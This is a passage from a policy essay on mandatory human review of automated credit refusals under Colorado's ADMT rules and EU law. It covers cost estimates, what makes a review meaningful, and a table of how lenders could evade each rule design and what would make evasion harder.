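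In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that Colorado's Department of Law has also given businesses no quantitative analysis of compliance costs, and he singles out human review as a high-impact obligation. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that anyone could have requested a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication. That is little time to read the draft and notice that the costs are missing. Legislators did estimate what enforcement would cost the state, so the public figures cover the department's costs but not the lenders'.

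To estimate the cost of reviews, a regulator needs to know only how many people ask for one, how long each takes and what a reviewer costs. Lenders know what they pay their staff, and they will soon know how many EU borrowers use their new right. The Colorado Attorney General's August draft would have required timestamps for each review, from which a lender could calculate how long reviews take. If lenders reported these figures, regulators could estimate the cost of requiring reviews and check claims that the requirement is unaffordable.

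### The value of being heard

An applicant may want someone to listen to her even if the lender still refuses her credit. Few people would call a court hearing a waste because the defendant turned out to be guilty. The cost per rescued borrower doesn't include the value of being heard, so every review that confirms a refusal appears as money lost.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give three reasons for human oversight of AI: it can correct errors, make somebody accountable, and bring empathy into a decision. In their example, a teacher talks to a failing student and learns that the student has to care for siblings. The teacher can extend a deadline, whereas a fixed standard would penalise the student. A credit reviewer has less freedom, since she is not allowed to approve a loan that the borrower is unlikely to repay. But she can consider that an applicant's missed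 payments all date from the months after a divorce, and explain whether that changes the decision.

In a government survey cited by the ICO, 91% of British adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human input. Züger and colleagues cite research in which people initially placed more trust in decisions that involved a person. But trust is a risky measure of a review, because a friendly call from an employee with no power to change the decision might increase trust as much as a real review would, and it would mislead the applicant about her chances.

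An applicant has been heard only if the reviewer considered what she said and could have acted on it. The August draft in Colorado required the lender's reply to give reasons specific to the evidence, not repeat the system's general logic. This offers a practical way to check whether reviewers considered what applicants said, since an auditor could read 50 replies and count how many mention anything the applicant wrote.

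If a reviewer has 15 minutes, a five-minute phone call may be worth more to the applicant than a second look at the score, and it may also bring out a missing fact. Not everyone wants a call, though. Someone refused a €60 instalment plan may just want to know why. Review on request handles this fairly well, because the people who care most about being heard are more likely to ask for it.

### Making lenders prove that review works

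Ben Green (2022), whom Corrêa and colleagues cite as doubting that law can make human oversight meaningful, holds that oversight duties promise protection they do not deliver. The remedy is to make the institution show that its oversight works, instead of assuming that it does because a person is present. Züger and colleagues describe a related worry that a firm may place an employee in an automated process mainly to have someone to blame, without giving her the means to influence the result.

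Züger and colleagues summarise nine roles that Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish for a human in the loop. These include correcting errors, protecting people's dignity, providing accountability and slowing the process down. The roles call for different staff. Correcting errors takes evidence and enough time to read it, while protecting dignity may take a conversation. A senior manager who chose the model is better placed to provide accountability than a junior reviewer with three minutes per case. Züger and colleagues think people are unlikely to be able to fulfil these roles in practice because laws and job instructions are imprecise.

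Corrêa and colleagues make a similar complaint about the AI Act. Overseers may rely too much on the system, know too little to challenge it or have too little time. The act uses training to address the lack of knowledge, but it has no rules on how long oversight should last or how the organisation should arrange it. A lender could therefore train its reviewers well but give them too many cases to use what they learned.

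It is hard to say what would count as proof that human review works, because lenders have no repayment records for declined applicants and so can't show directly that their reviewers made the right choices. If the law demanded such proof, lenders might produce long reports that small competitors could not afford. A legislature might also conclude that review does not work and abolish it, and declined applicants would lose the chance to have a person reconsider the decision.

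Colorado has already moved away from similar duties. Its 2024 act required annual impact assessments, a written risk-management programme and reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. According to Bowen (2026), a lawyer who advises financial institutions, the new act dropped all three after the industry objected to the old law's breadth and overlap with federal rules. Applicants who are wrongly refused can still ask for a review, but the act no longer requires lenders to assess each year whether their systems treat similar applicants badly.

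Those who want proof that human review works can ask a lender to show that its reviewers find false entries and missing documents, and that they do not approve applicants who were correctly refused. This is narrower than showing that reviewers make better predictions, and it requires no repayment data from declined applicants. The right to a review can stay in force while the lender collects this evidence, because an annual report does not help someone who needs a loan this month.

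### How lenders could evade each rule

A lawmaker who wants more than a general duty of review could choose among several designs, most of which can be combined. The table applies them to the lender in the worked example.

| Rule | What it demands | How a lender could evade it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every decline | 118 reviewers at 15 minutes per case | Confirm refusals unread, or record them as incomplete applications | Outside checks of a random sample |
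| Review on request | 2.4 reviewers if 2% ask | Hide the link, or demand needless documents | Published request rates |
| Exempt loans below a set size | Fewer reviews | Split one loan into several small ones | Adding up all the credit a person applies for |
| Minimum time per case | Up to the full minimum even for easy cases | Leave the file open while doing something else | Checks of the written reasons |
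| Cap on cases per reviewer | Enough staff to stay below the cap | Give reviewers other work as well | A cap per hour spent on reviews |
| Publish request and overturn rates | A yearly count | Decline more people at first, then overturn the obvious mistakes | Publishing approval rates too |
| Test reviewers with planted errors | About $1,800 for 100 test files | Warn staff, or plant only easy errors | Test files from the regulator |

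A rule that covers every decline depends heavily on how it defines a decline. AFSA asked Colorado to confirm that rejecting an application for a missing income field is not a decision that triggers the act. That reading is sensible for an ordinary incomplete form, but a lender that paid $17.65 to review each decline would have a reason to make its forms easier to leave incomplete.

Setting a minimum loan size for human review takes protection away from the people who borrow least, who often have the least money. A minimum of $366, the loan size that just covers the cost of a 15-minute review under the earlier figures, would exclude most instalment purchases. A false bureau entry that blocks a $60 purchase today may block a car loan next year, so the lender would save money by leaving the mistake for someone else to find. A lender could instead keep the right to review for all loans and vary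 the length of the review by case.

A minimum review time wastes effort on easy cases. Suppose that half of the 12,000 requests take 3 minutes and half take 27, for an average of 15. A 15-minute minimum would add 12 minutes to each easy case, raising the average to 21 minutes and the number of reviewers needed from 2.4 to 3.3. A cap on cases per day avoids this problem. A reviewer in the example completes 27 cases a day at 15 minutes each, and a cap set at that number lets her spend 3 minutes on one file and 40 on another. But if she also has to sell loans for half the day, the same cap leaves her only about seven and a half minutes per case.

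Published figures are most useful for comparing lenders. If 2% of declined applicants ask for a review at one lender and 0.1% at a similar one, the second has probably made it harder to ask. Overturn rates are harder to interpret. Colorado's August draft treated a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review, but AFSA pointed out that a reversal may only show that the software had malfunctioned. The overturn rate in the British scheme fell partly because banks had begun to recheck applications before refusing them, and a regulator that demanded a high rate would have penalised them for it. A lender could also raise its overturn rate by offering €200 to people who had asked for €5,000, so the published figures should include how much successful applicants received.

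Planted errors test the reviewers most directly. The test files should include correct refusals as well as wrong ones, because a reviewer who approved everyone would otherwise get a perfect score. If the lender's team catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%, which is precise enough to tell a careful team from one that confirms every decision the software makes. A regulator could build the files from real cases that other lenders had overturned, so that staff do not learn to recognise invented applicants. If the team fails, the rules could require the lender to give its reviewers more time, or to refer more applications to people before declining them, until the team passes.

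A review team that passes a planted-error test still helps only the applicants whose files it sees. The test does not cover declined applicants who never found the link to request a review or who assumed that the lender would not change its mind. To find out how often that happens, the regulator would have to require lenders to offer a review to a random sample of declined applicants who did not ask for one.
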